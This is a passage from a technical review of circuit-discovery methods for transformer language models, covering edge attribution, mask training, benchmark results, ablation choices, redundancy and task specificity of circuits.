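*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all versions of EAP need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. This suits templates with interchangeable names but is much harder to arrange for ordinary text, which may have no natural counterpart that differs in just one respect.

### Choosing edges from their scores

Keeping the edges with the highest scores doesn't necessarily produce a working circuit. A head may keep its outgoing edges but lose all its incoming ones, so it receives only corrupted input and contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues delete such disconnected parts before testing a circuit. On subject–verb agreement, this removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

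They simplify the problem by building the circuit greedily. The search starts with only the output node, then repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Every node it adds therefore has a path to the output, but may not have one from the embedding. Because the search uses absolute scores, the circuit also includes components that hurt the model's performance.

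Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG for scoring but changed this selection step. The same edge can have a positive score on some examples of a task and a negative score on others, so they recomputed the scores on random resamples of the data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the largest positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in absolute value. They also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which looks for the best-scoring set of edges as a whole, subject to constraints.

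### Training a mask over the edges

Scores treat each edge separately, so they can't register that two edges matter only together. Mask methods adjust all the edges at once. Each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1, and each receiver's input becomes

input to v = Σᵤ [ m zᵤ + (1 − m) z′ᵤ ]

An edge with m = 1 carries its clean value and one with m = 0 its corrupted value, just as in a test of faithfulness. Values in between are blends, which let gradient descent tune every m gradually. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training minimises

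loss = KL(full model, masked model) + λ × (expected number of edges kept)

where a larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

Left alone, this training could settle on values like 0.4 for many edges. That isn't a circuit, and rounding the values to 0 or 1 afterwards might ruin the match with the full model. Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, avoids this with a relaxed binary mask known as the hard concrete distribution. At every training step, it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes

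s = σ( [log r − log(1 − r) + log α] / β )

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and training adjusts log α. The second line stretches s slightly beyond both ends of the range and clips it, so m is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With a typical β of 2/3, an edge with log α = 0 is fully off about 17 per cent of the time, fully on equally often, and in between the rest of the time. At log α = 5 it is fully on 97 per cent of the time, and at log α = −5 it is fully off just as often. Because the chance of being on is a smooth function of log α, gradient descent can reduce the expected number of edges directly. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target share of edges to remove and adjust the penalty during training until the mask reaches it.

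This takes far more compute than EAP-IG, since every training step needs a forward and a backward pass, and training takes many steps. But the resulting circuits are smaller. On standard tasks in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of earlier methods with less than half the edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that optimisation methods usually find sparser circuits than patching or gradient scores.

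Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, as it evaluated logical expressions such as "not True and False". They found one circuit for prompts that explain the task and another for prompts that give worked examples. Each circuit leaves out more than 99.96 per cent of the edges and performs about as well as the full model.

CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads, which gives about 3.9 million edges by the same count that gave 32,491 for GPT-2 small. The remaining 0.04 per cent could therefore be as many as 1,550 edges, over twenty times the size of the greater-than circuit that ACDC found. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a circuit in a large model can be a tiny share of the graph and still be much too big to read.

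DiscoGP trains masks over the model's individual weights as well as its edges. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP as the first algorithm to combine the two, and extends it to speech models. DiscoGP relaxes its masks differently, using exact 0s and 1s in the forward pass and treating the switch as a smooth function in the backward pass. Masking weights lets it remove parts of a head, whereas an edge mask alone can only keep or drop the head's whole contribution. Other methods prune down to single neurons.

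Mask methods are prone to two errors. First, they too can miss redundant components, because the penalty on size favors removing any edge that another edge can replace. When Conmy and colleagues tried Subnetwork Probing, an older mask method, on their OR gate, it kept only one of the two heads.

The second is that training may assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. To test this, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model's attention matrices and MLP biases, which destroyed the behaviour under study. A sound method should then find no working circuit. ACDC largely passed this test, but Subnetwork Probing still brought the scrambled model closer to the original's outputs, especially with zero ablation. Its masks covered nodes, not edges, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Edge Pruning. But the risk should grow with the number of switches, and Edge Pruning has tens of thousands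 even in GPT-2 small.

### Giving each token position its own edges

In most of these methods, an edge stands for the connection between two components at every token position. This loses information in two ways. First, effects at different positions can cancel. If corrupting an edge at the position of a name lowers the logit difference by 0.8, and corrupting it at the last token raises the logit difference by 0.7, its total score is only −0.1, and it ranks below an edge with an effect of −0.2 at one position and none elsewhere. Second, a circuit that needs an edge at one position has to include it at all of them, which makes the circuit look more general than it is.

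A shared edge can also hide that a head does different jobs at different positions. In the small model that completes Python documentation, researchers had already found by hand that head 1.4 has separate functions at two positions. ACDC kept that head, but Conmy and colleagues note that its two functions could not be discovered from ACDC's output.

For one task, in which GPT-2 small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with "she", the graph did separate token positions. It had separate nodes for five of the tokens and grouped the rest. In the resulting circuit, the node with the most incoming edges was the layer 7 MLP at the word "is", a token that carries no information about gender. The model seems to gather information about Sarah there before using it at the end of the sentence. A graph with shared positions would have shown that this MLP matters, but not at which token.

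Treating positions separately is easy when all prompts have the same length and structure. With varied sentences, the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a preposition in the next, so scores can't be meaningfully averaged by position. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides each prompt into spans with the same role across prompts, such as "subject" or "object", however many tokens each contains. A language model can write the schema and apply it to the data. Haklay and colleagues compute EAP scores separately for each span, including for the edges along which attention carries information between spans. The resulting circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size that didn't distinguish positions. However, the graph to search is much larger, and the circuit applies only to prompts that fit the schema.

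### Decomposition and reinforcement learning

Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a remainder, then carries the two parts separately through the later layers to measure how much of the output comes from that component. The method needs neither patching nor gradients. It is one of thirteen discovery algorithms in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that gives them a common interface and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

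In MechRL, Khadka uses reinforcement learning to train a program, by trial and error, to prune edges from a shortlist that EAP-IG supplies. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scored edges. But EAP-IG with a greedy search was more efficient, so the extra training is not yet worthwhile.

### Results on a common benchmark

Most of these comparisons use different tasks, prompts and measures, and methods often agree only weakly on which edges belong in a circuit. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) gives the methods a common test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on it. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit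 arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

A method has to produce nine circuits for each model and task, containing from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the edges. The benchmark plots their faithfulness against their size and computes two areas. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so a perfect method scores 0. The table gives the results, on test data that entrants couldn't see, for the three combinations of model and task that nearly all the methods were run on.

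| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 (CMD / CPR) | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 (CMD / CPR) | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 (CMD / CPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / – | 0.72 / – | 0.73 / – |
| Patching each edge | – / 2.30 | – / 1.21 | – / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
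| Average of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The rows for Edge Pruning and for the average of four methods come from an entry by Mondorf and colleagues. They used EAP-IG's scores as the starting values of log α, which gives the slow mask training a head start. They then averaged the result with the scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. This average had the highest CPR in all three columns.

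EAP-IG's advantage over EAP depends on the metric. EAP-IG had a higher CPR in all eleven combinations of model and task. Its CMD was better in four, equal in four and worse in three: the colour questions in Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and the harder set of science questions in Llama-3.1. Patching each edge, which has no approximation error, gave a lower CPR than EAP-IG on both Qwen-2.5 tasks. So the exact effect of each edge by itself isn't necessarily the best guide to which edges work well as a group.

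A CPR of 2.43 means that, on average, the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model did. The same circuits can't also have a CMD of 0.03, because if their scores average 2.43, their average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The two numbers in each cell must therefore come from different selections of edges, one that prioritises helpful edges and one that also includes harmful ones. CMD is the more relevant number for understanding what the model does.

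The method from Nikankin and colleagues had the best or joint-best CMD on several combinations of task and model, but no method was best on all of them. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, theirs scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG (0.14) and EAP (0.09). A method by Brunello and colleagues, which scores complete paths instead of edges, had a CMD of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 but a much worse 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

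*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a version of RelP on Llama-3.1 and reports the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JunTALearner, which accounts for interactions between components, and tests it on twelve combinations with circuits made of whole nodes. Its CMD averages 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a rival method, MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model.

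Very small circuits have little effect on the benchmark scores. Both areas measure circuit size in proportion to the number of edges, so circuits below 1 per cent of the graph occupy one hundredth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits failed completely below 1 per cent and matched the model perfectly above it would have a CMD of about 0.01, as good as the best entries in the table. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is 325 edges, nearly five times as many as ACDC kept for the greater-than task.

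## How does the test a circuit must pass change its size and content?

A circuit's size means little unless we know which test the circuit had to pass. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports one circuit of three edges and a set of others that average 2,195 edges. Every edge outside the circuit was set to zero in both cases, but the tests differed. The three-edge circuit only had to favour "Mary" over "John", which it did on 86.7 per cent of prompts. The search for the larger circuits had to keep the probabilities of all possible next tokens close to the full model's.

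### One circuit, many scores

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared some ways of patching and of scoring the results. Miller and colleagues examined a wider range of variations. In their account, an ablation experiment involves six choices:

- the units of the graph, such as heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths;
- the replacement value (zero, a mean, noise, or the value from another prompt);
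- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to start from the clean prompt and remove information, or from the corrupted prompt and restore it;
- whether to change the circuit or everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Its original score of 87 per cent came from mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges at specific positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent, even though this version is the closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Patching in activations from other prompts gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant. Calculating the means from more prompts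 also raised the score.

The order of averaging also changed the score. Suppose the full model favours the right name by a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 138. On real prompts, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some of the percentages were in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name and the divisor is close to zero.

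The test is more lenient when it starts from the corrupted prompt. The researcher copies the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run, so components outside the circuit can receive them and pass them on. When the run starts from the clean prompt and every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted values, clean information can only travel through the circuit.

Patching can add information as well as delete it. In one task, a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, names an athlete's sport from three possible answers. With all its activations replaced by means, it is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. If the replacements instead come from a prompt about someone who plays a different sport, it is right 0 per cent of the time, because the new activations favour a wrong answer.

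### What the circuit has to supply itself

Mean ablation and patching keep whatever is the same across the prompts, even if the circuit leaves out the edges that carry it. Zero ablation removes this information too, so the circuit has to include those edges. Miller and colleagues show the difference in a tiny transformer whose true computation is known because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge, from the embedding to a head in the second layer, carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching this edge changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model.

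Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, then tested three discovery algorithms that use or approximate patching. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues counted only the edges that matter under patching, and ran all three algorithms on edges, all three recovered the resulting circuit perfectly. Both versions of the circuit are valid. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should include only those that determine which name.

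In GPT-2 small this choice changes the size several times over. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran several algorithms on the indirect-object task, with these average results:

| Algorithm | Outside the circuit | What the circuit has to match | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Values from another prompt | All next-token probabilities | 353 | 90.8% |
| ACDC | Zero | All next-token probabilities | 2,195 | 87.5% |
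| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | The right answer | 320 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | All next-token probabilities | 499 | 97.0% |

The two ACDC rows use the same threshold, but zero ablation makes the circuits six times as large. The two Edge Pruning rows differ only in the measure. Matching every probability takes more edges than getting the answer right, and the larger circuits are slightly less accurate, presumably because some of their edges help predict words other than the two names. On the Python documentation task, the same change roughly doubled the circuit from 1,749 to 3,428 edges, and accuracy fell from 99.8 to 88.3 per cent.

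The stricter test also made repeated runs agree more. The Edge Pruning circuits for the indirect-object task had 35 edges in common when they had to match only the right answer, and 226 when they had to match all the probabilities. A strict test rules out most of the many sets of edges that the algorithm could choose under a loose one. Even the stricter test here uses prompts from one narrow task, which is much less demanding than requiring a circuit to reproduce the model's output on ordinary text.

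The threshold has a similarly large effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using eleven thresholds spaced by a factor of about 2.5. They chose a threshold as a compromise between circuit size and KL divergence. Moving one step from it changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so the number of edges was roughly inversely proportional to the threshold, and there was no obvious point at which the circuit was complete.

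### Testing nodes instead of edges

Many algorithms select edges, but researchers often test the resulting circuit by keeping or removing whole nodes. In one common version, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, the test keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains at least one of them. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small includes only one edge out of head 5.5, to the query of head 8.6. Source-level evaluation keeps all 224 of the head's outgoing edges: one to the MLP in its own layer, 37 to each of the six later layers, and one to the output.

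They measured the effect on a deliberately incomplete circuit, containing only the edges that ACDC selected under all five experimental conditions. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, this circuit gave the right answer about 12 per cent of the time when they kept only its own edges. Source-level evaluation raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points, so a circuit that lacks most of the edges it needs can look nearly perfect. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, the increase was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can inflate the complete circuits' accuracy less, because it was already 88 per cent in Pythia-1.4b with only their own edges.

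In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a set of small transformers whose correct circuits are specified as lists of nodes. To make one of these circuits behave the same way in an edge-level test, they had to keep every outgoing edge of its nodes, which increased its edge count from 30 to 587.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If tests disagree, the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits may not be the better one. Geng and colleagues ran four discovery algorithms up to 30 times each on four tasks: indirect objects, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They then measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the full model. Both tests used patching from other prompts. For pairs of equal-sized circuits from the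 same algorithm, the table shows how often the more faithful one behaved worse.

| Algorithm | Pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher | Average difference in behaviour in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (a trained mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so most of these cases are close. Picking at random would choose the worse circuit in up to half of the pairs. Faithfulness is therefore informative, but a narrow lead is weak evidence that one circuit is better. Changing the formula hardly helped. Across the four algorithms, the worse circuit scored better in 18.0 per cent of pairs with KL divergence, 16.4 per cent with the logit difference and 17.6 per cent with the difference in probability.

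The choice of ablation mattered more. When Geng and colleagues scored faithfulness with mean ablation, the error rate for KL divergence rose from 18.0 to 27.6 per cent, and with zero ablation it rose to 41.2 per cent. They also built circuits by swapping some edges of a known circuit for random ones. On the greater-than task, the worse of two such circuits scored higher under zero ablation in 53.4 per cent of pairs, by an average of 25.5 points. But they still measured behaviour with patching, so these figures partly reflect disagreement between two kinds of ablation and don't show that patching is the correct one.

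Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the edges outside the circuit, which carry values from another prompt during the test. The circuit's components still compute normally, but some of their inputs are altered, and this may happen to affect one circuit less than another. To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the true values of some edges outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs they found a selection of edges that corrected the ranking, including on prompts they hadn't used in the search. Sometimes restoring 17 edges into a single component was enough. They tried up to 50 selections per pair, so the experiment shows that the values outside the circuits can determine the ranking, but it doesn't show which values make the test fair.

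### Redundancy as AND and OR gates

Redundant paths make the result depend on the direction of the test. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe this using logic gates in which two components, the senders, feed a third, the receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver works only if both senders are intact. In an OR gate, either sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes a share.

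A researcher can start from the clean prompt and corrupt one edge at a time (noising), or start from the corrupted prompt and restore one edge at a time (denoising).

| Gate | Corrupt one sender, starting clean | Restore one sender, starting corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The receiver stops working | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | The receiver starts working |
| ADDER | The receiver loses one share | The receiver gains one share |

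When a method scores every edge separately, as EAP does, noising finds both paths of an AND gate but neither path of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. ACDC and mask training instead keep one path of an OR gate, as they did in Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer.

The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every edge of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one edge of each AND gate. A circuit that must pass both tests needs every edge of all three gate types. If ten heads could each signal to a receiver which name is repeated, a faithful circuit would need only one of those ten edges, while the removal test would require all ten. Some researchers who divide a model's parameters into smaller parts use an even stricter test, in which an optimiser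 searches for the most damaging combination of ablations.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small by running ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning in both directions. They classed edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. Removing a single OR edge changed the output little, as the theory predicts. OR gates mostly joined components that do the same job, much as backup heads can take over from name movers, while AND gates joined components with different jobs. This sorting is approximate because it requires the two circuits to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will be misclassed as AND. The sorting also leaves out interactions such as exclusive OR, in which the receiver works only if exactly one sender is active.

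They then searched in both directions at once. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, and the two kinds were about equally faithful. Repeated runs also agreed more. For 1,000-edge circuits on the indirect-object task, two Edge Pruning runs disagreed on about 90 fewer edges on average. So some of the variation between runs comes from arbitrary choices within OR gates.

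### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They found one circuit with DiscoGP, which trains a mask over the edges, then trained another with an extra penalty on every edge the first had used. They set all edges outside the circuit to zero, and the training also rewarded circuits whose removal left the model unable to do the task.

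On the indirect-object task, circuit A had 1,158 edges and circuit B had 1,289. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was small but about twice what chance would give. On grammar tasks and Python documentation, the overlap between such pairs ranged from 5.1 to 11.0 per cent, and every circuit was more than 91 per cent accurate.

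They conclude that GPT-2 small contains many different mechanisms for the same task. These are supposed to be active together in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which become more important after an ablation. But the paper's own removal test makes it hard to see A and B as independent. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so accuracy should stay high if B can do the task without A in the otherwise intact model. It fell to 46.2 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when the rest of the model is ablated.

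The few edges that recur also seem to matter. The circuits from 20 runs averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost never all share even one edge. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that the core of 11 shared edges was over 90 per cent accurate on its own. They then reduced it to the circuit of three edges, which runs from the embedding to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

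Head 10.7 is a surprising choice, because in the full model it attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. The circuit's wiring suggests why it helps here. Its query and key receive no input, so it attends equally to every position, which includes "John" twice and "Mary" once. If it lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it lowers "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. On this reading, the circuit gets the answer by counting names. High accuracy under zero ablation would then be weak evidence of how GPT-2 small normally does the task.

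Chen, Jin and colleagues also asked whether the three edges are indispensable. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit for the whole task with more than 80 per cent accuracy. They did find working circuits after splitting the prompts by whether the repeated name comes first or second. But within each group the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated. Success on this easier task doesn't show that those edges are unnecessary for the original task.

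The paper supports its conclusion with a theorem that explains why many circuits can pass an accuracy test. If each edge adds a roughly fixed vector to the final residual stream, every circuit corresponds to a sum of some of these vectors. There are so many possible sums that some are nearly equal even though their circuits share few edges. Small differences between sums need not change the top answer. For example, if the full model gives the right token a lead of 3 and a circuit shifts each logit by at most 1, the lead is still at least 1. The theorem leaves out layer normalisation, treats the model as approximately linear, and requires only that the top answer stays the same. It doesn't show whether the model uses these circuits.

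### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can also have different edges but carry out the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the same five words again, and the model must predict the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

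In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared only 37 per cent of their combined edges, and those for rare words were larger. But circuits from different sets of prompts within the same band shared only 38 per cent, so most of the variation had little to do with word frequency. Edges that looked specific to rare words were also almost as useful for common ones. In the same model, adding the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core common to all five raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in that condition and by 73 points in the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

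A less strict core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuits in every model larger than Pythia-70m. Much of what the circuits share is the familiar pairing of previous-token heads and induction heads. When the researchers replaced the stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band, the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, again except in Pythia-70m. This is weaker evidence, because the replacement worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, whatever computation produced it.

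To check that the method could recognise two different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it has to recall a memorised answer. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their edges, compared with 79 per cent for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same pattern as the copying task, and edges from one band helped the other bands 94 to 99 per cent as much as those bands' own edges did.

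This doesn't directly refute Chen, Jin and colleagues, who deliberately made their circuits differ, used zero ablation and reached an overlap of 4 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues used patching and ran ACDC without forcing the circuits to differ, which gave overlaps of 37 per cent or more. Under zero ablation, the copying circuits in the three largest models fell to near-chance accuracy. Nobody has applied the transfer test to circuits as different as A and B, so it remains open whether those two carry out the same computation.

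Bayat Makou and colleagues give three reasons why circuits for the same task might differ. The search algorithm may be unstable, several small subgraphs may capture the same computation, or the model may have several independent routes to the answer. They find direct support for the first two, and consider their results compatible with the third but not evidence for it. They say that showing independent routes would require finding several circuits and running targeted ablations on them. For everyday use, they recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

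## Do different tasks use different heads and MLP layers?

A circuit can be faithful and appear in every run of the search yet reveal little about its task. If a model used the same components to add numbers and to pick out names, finding them in the addition circuit wouldn't explain how the model adds. Li and Subramani therefore compared circuits for six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

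### Consistency and specificity

For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every component with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They repeated the procedure with RelP, and with single MLP neurons as the units. They then calculated three measures, taking the last two from accuracy on 200 other examples after setting the ablated units to zero:

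- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If 62 of an example's 70 components do, its reuse is 89 per cent.
- Necessity, as before, is the extra damage from ablating the task's circuit instead of a matching random set.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy that a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average that it loses without each of the other five circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without the others, the gap is one point.

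| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG finds largely the same heads and MLP layers across examples of a task, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Few neurons recur across a task's examples, but ablating the task's own neuron circuit does far more damage than ablating another task's. Zero ablation doesn't explain this difference. With mean ablation, ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit still did only 1.6 points more damage than ablating another task's for heads and MLP layers, compared with 36.1 points more for neurons.

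A gap near zero can also mean that the ablation is too destructive to distinguish between the circuits. If removing either circuit reduces accuracy to zero, the gap is zero whatever the circuits contain. Smaller circuits partly avoid this problem. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

High reuse also doesn't mean that a model is good at a task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training, counting a component as reused only if it appeared in at least 95 per cent of a task's example circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent, when the model still performed near chance on most of the tasks. After about 400 billion tokens, it stayed at or below 26 per cent until the final phase of training.

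### How much the circuits overlap

Li and Subramani attribute the low specificity to overlap between circuits. They measured it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had a mean index of 0.56. At that index, two circuits of 70 components share about 50, because 50 / (70 + 70 − 50) ≈ 0.56. Two random sets of 70 from Llama-3.2-3B's 700 components would share about seven.

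The average hides a large difference between models. In the two Gemma models, the index for any pair of tasks was between 0.62 and 1. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so an example's circuit contains 24, and on addition prompts nearly all 24 were MLP layers, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 layers out of 26 share at least 22, which gives an index of at least 0.85 even if the tasks have nothing in common. The control for necessity also fails here, because it needs a matching set of components from outside the circuit, and only two MLP layers remain there.

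In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shared 26 components on average with another task's circuit, while 31 were only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other. This gives an overlap index of about 0.29. Yet the mean specificity gap was −0.6 points, so a moderate overlap was enough to remove any specificity.

To find out which components cause the damage when ablated, Li and Subramani took only those that appear in every example's circuit. For each pair of tasks, they ablated the shared and exclusive components separately. Ablating the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually harmed the other task at least as much. But ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and an average of 25 per cent on the other tasks. So even units as coarse as whole components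 are sometimes task-specific.

The discovery method changed the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had a mean index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two different tasks under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP. The RelP component circuits were also barely necessary, as the table shows, so the two methods differ in which components they identify as important as well as in how specific those components appear to be.

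### Why nearly every circuit includes whole MLP layers

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP layers, half of the model's 28, even though MLP layers make up only 4 per cent of its components.

Different tasks share MLP layers partly because of how attribution scores add up. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so its score is the sum of their scores. Each layer in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, and the whole layer can rank highly even if only a small share of them matter to the task. Suppose addition uses 100 neurons in a layer and the indirect-object task uses 100 others. The layer counts as a shared component even though the tasks have no neurons in common, and ablating it for one task also removes the neurons that the other needs. A whole layer is therefore polysemantic (it does several unrelated jobs on different inputs)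 even if each neuron has only one job.

MLP layers may also do work that every task requires. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers store knowledge, convert tokens into a more useful form and adjust information about position. Removing only the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small made the model fail at identifying indirect objects, which offers some support for this suggestion.

The other three shared components were heads, and their attention patterns suggest general functions. From the last token, head 4.10 puts 76 per cent of its attention on the marker that begins every text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Head 15.18 attends mostly to the body of the prompt. It puts 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition, 47 per cent on the truth values in logical expressions and 47 per cent on the names in indirect-object prompts. Head 9.21 splits its attention between the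 opening marker and the prompt, where it attends especially to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 MLP layers do, so their account of these layers remains a hypothesis.

### Neurons and learned features

The neuron circuits for different tasks had few neurons in common. Their Jaccard index was never above 0.19, except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. If the shared layers mainly did work common to all tasks, these circuits should share many more neurons. So most of the overlap between components seems to come from treating thousands of neurons as one node. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both discovery methods score a unit by how much its output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. A neuron that does the same general work on both prompts gets a score near zero, so it would be missing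 from these circuits even if every task needed it.

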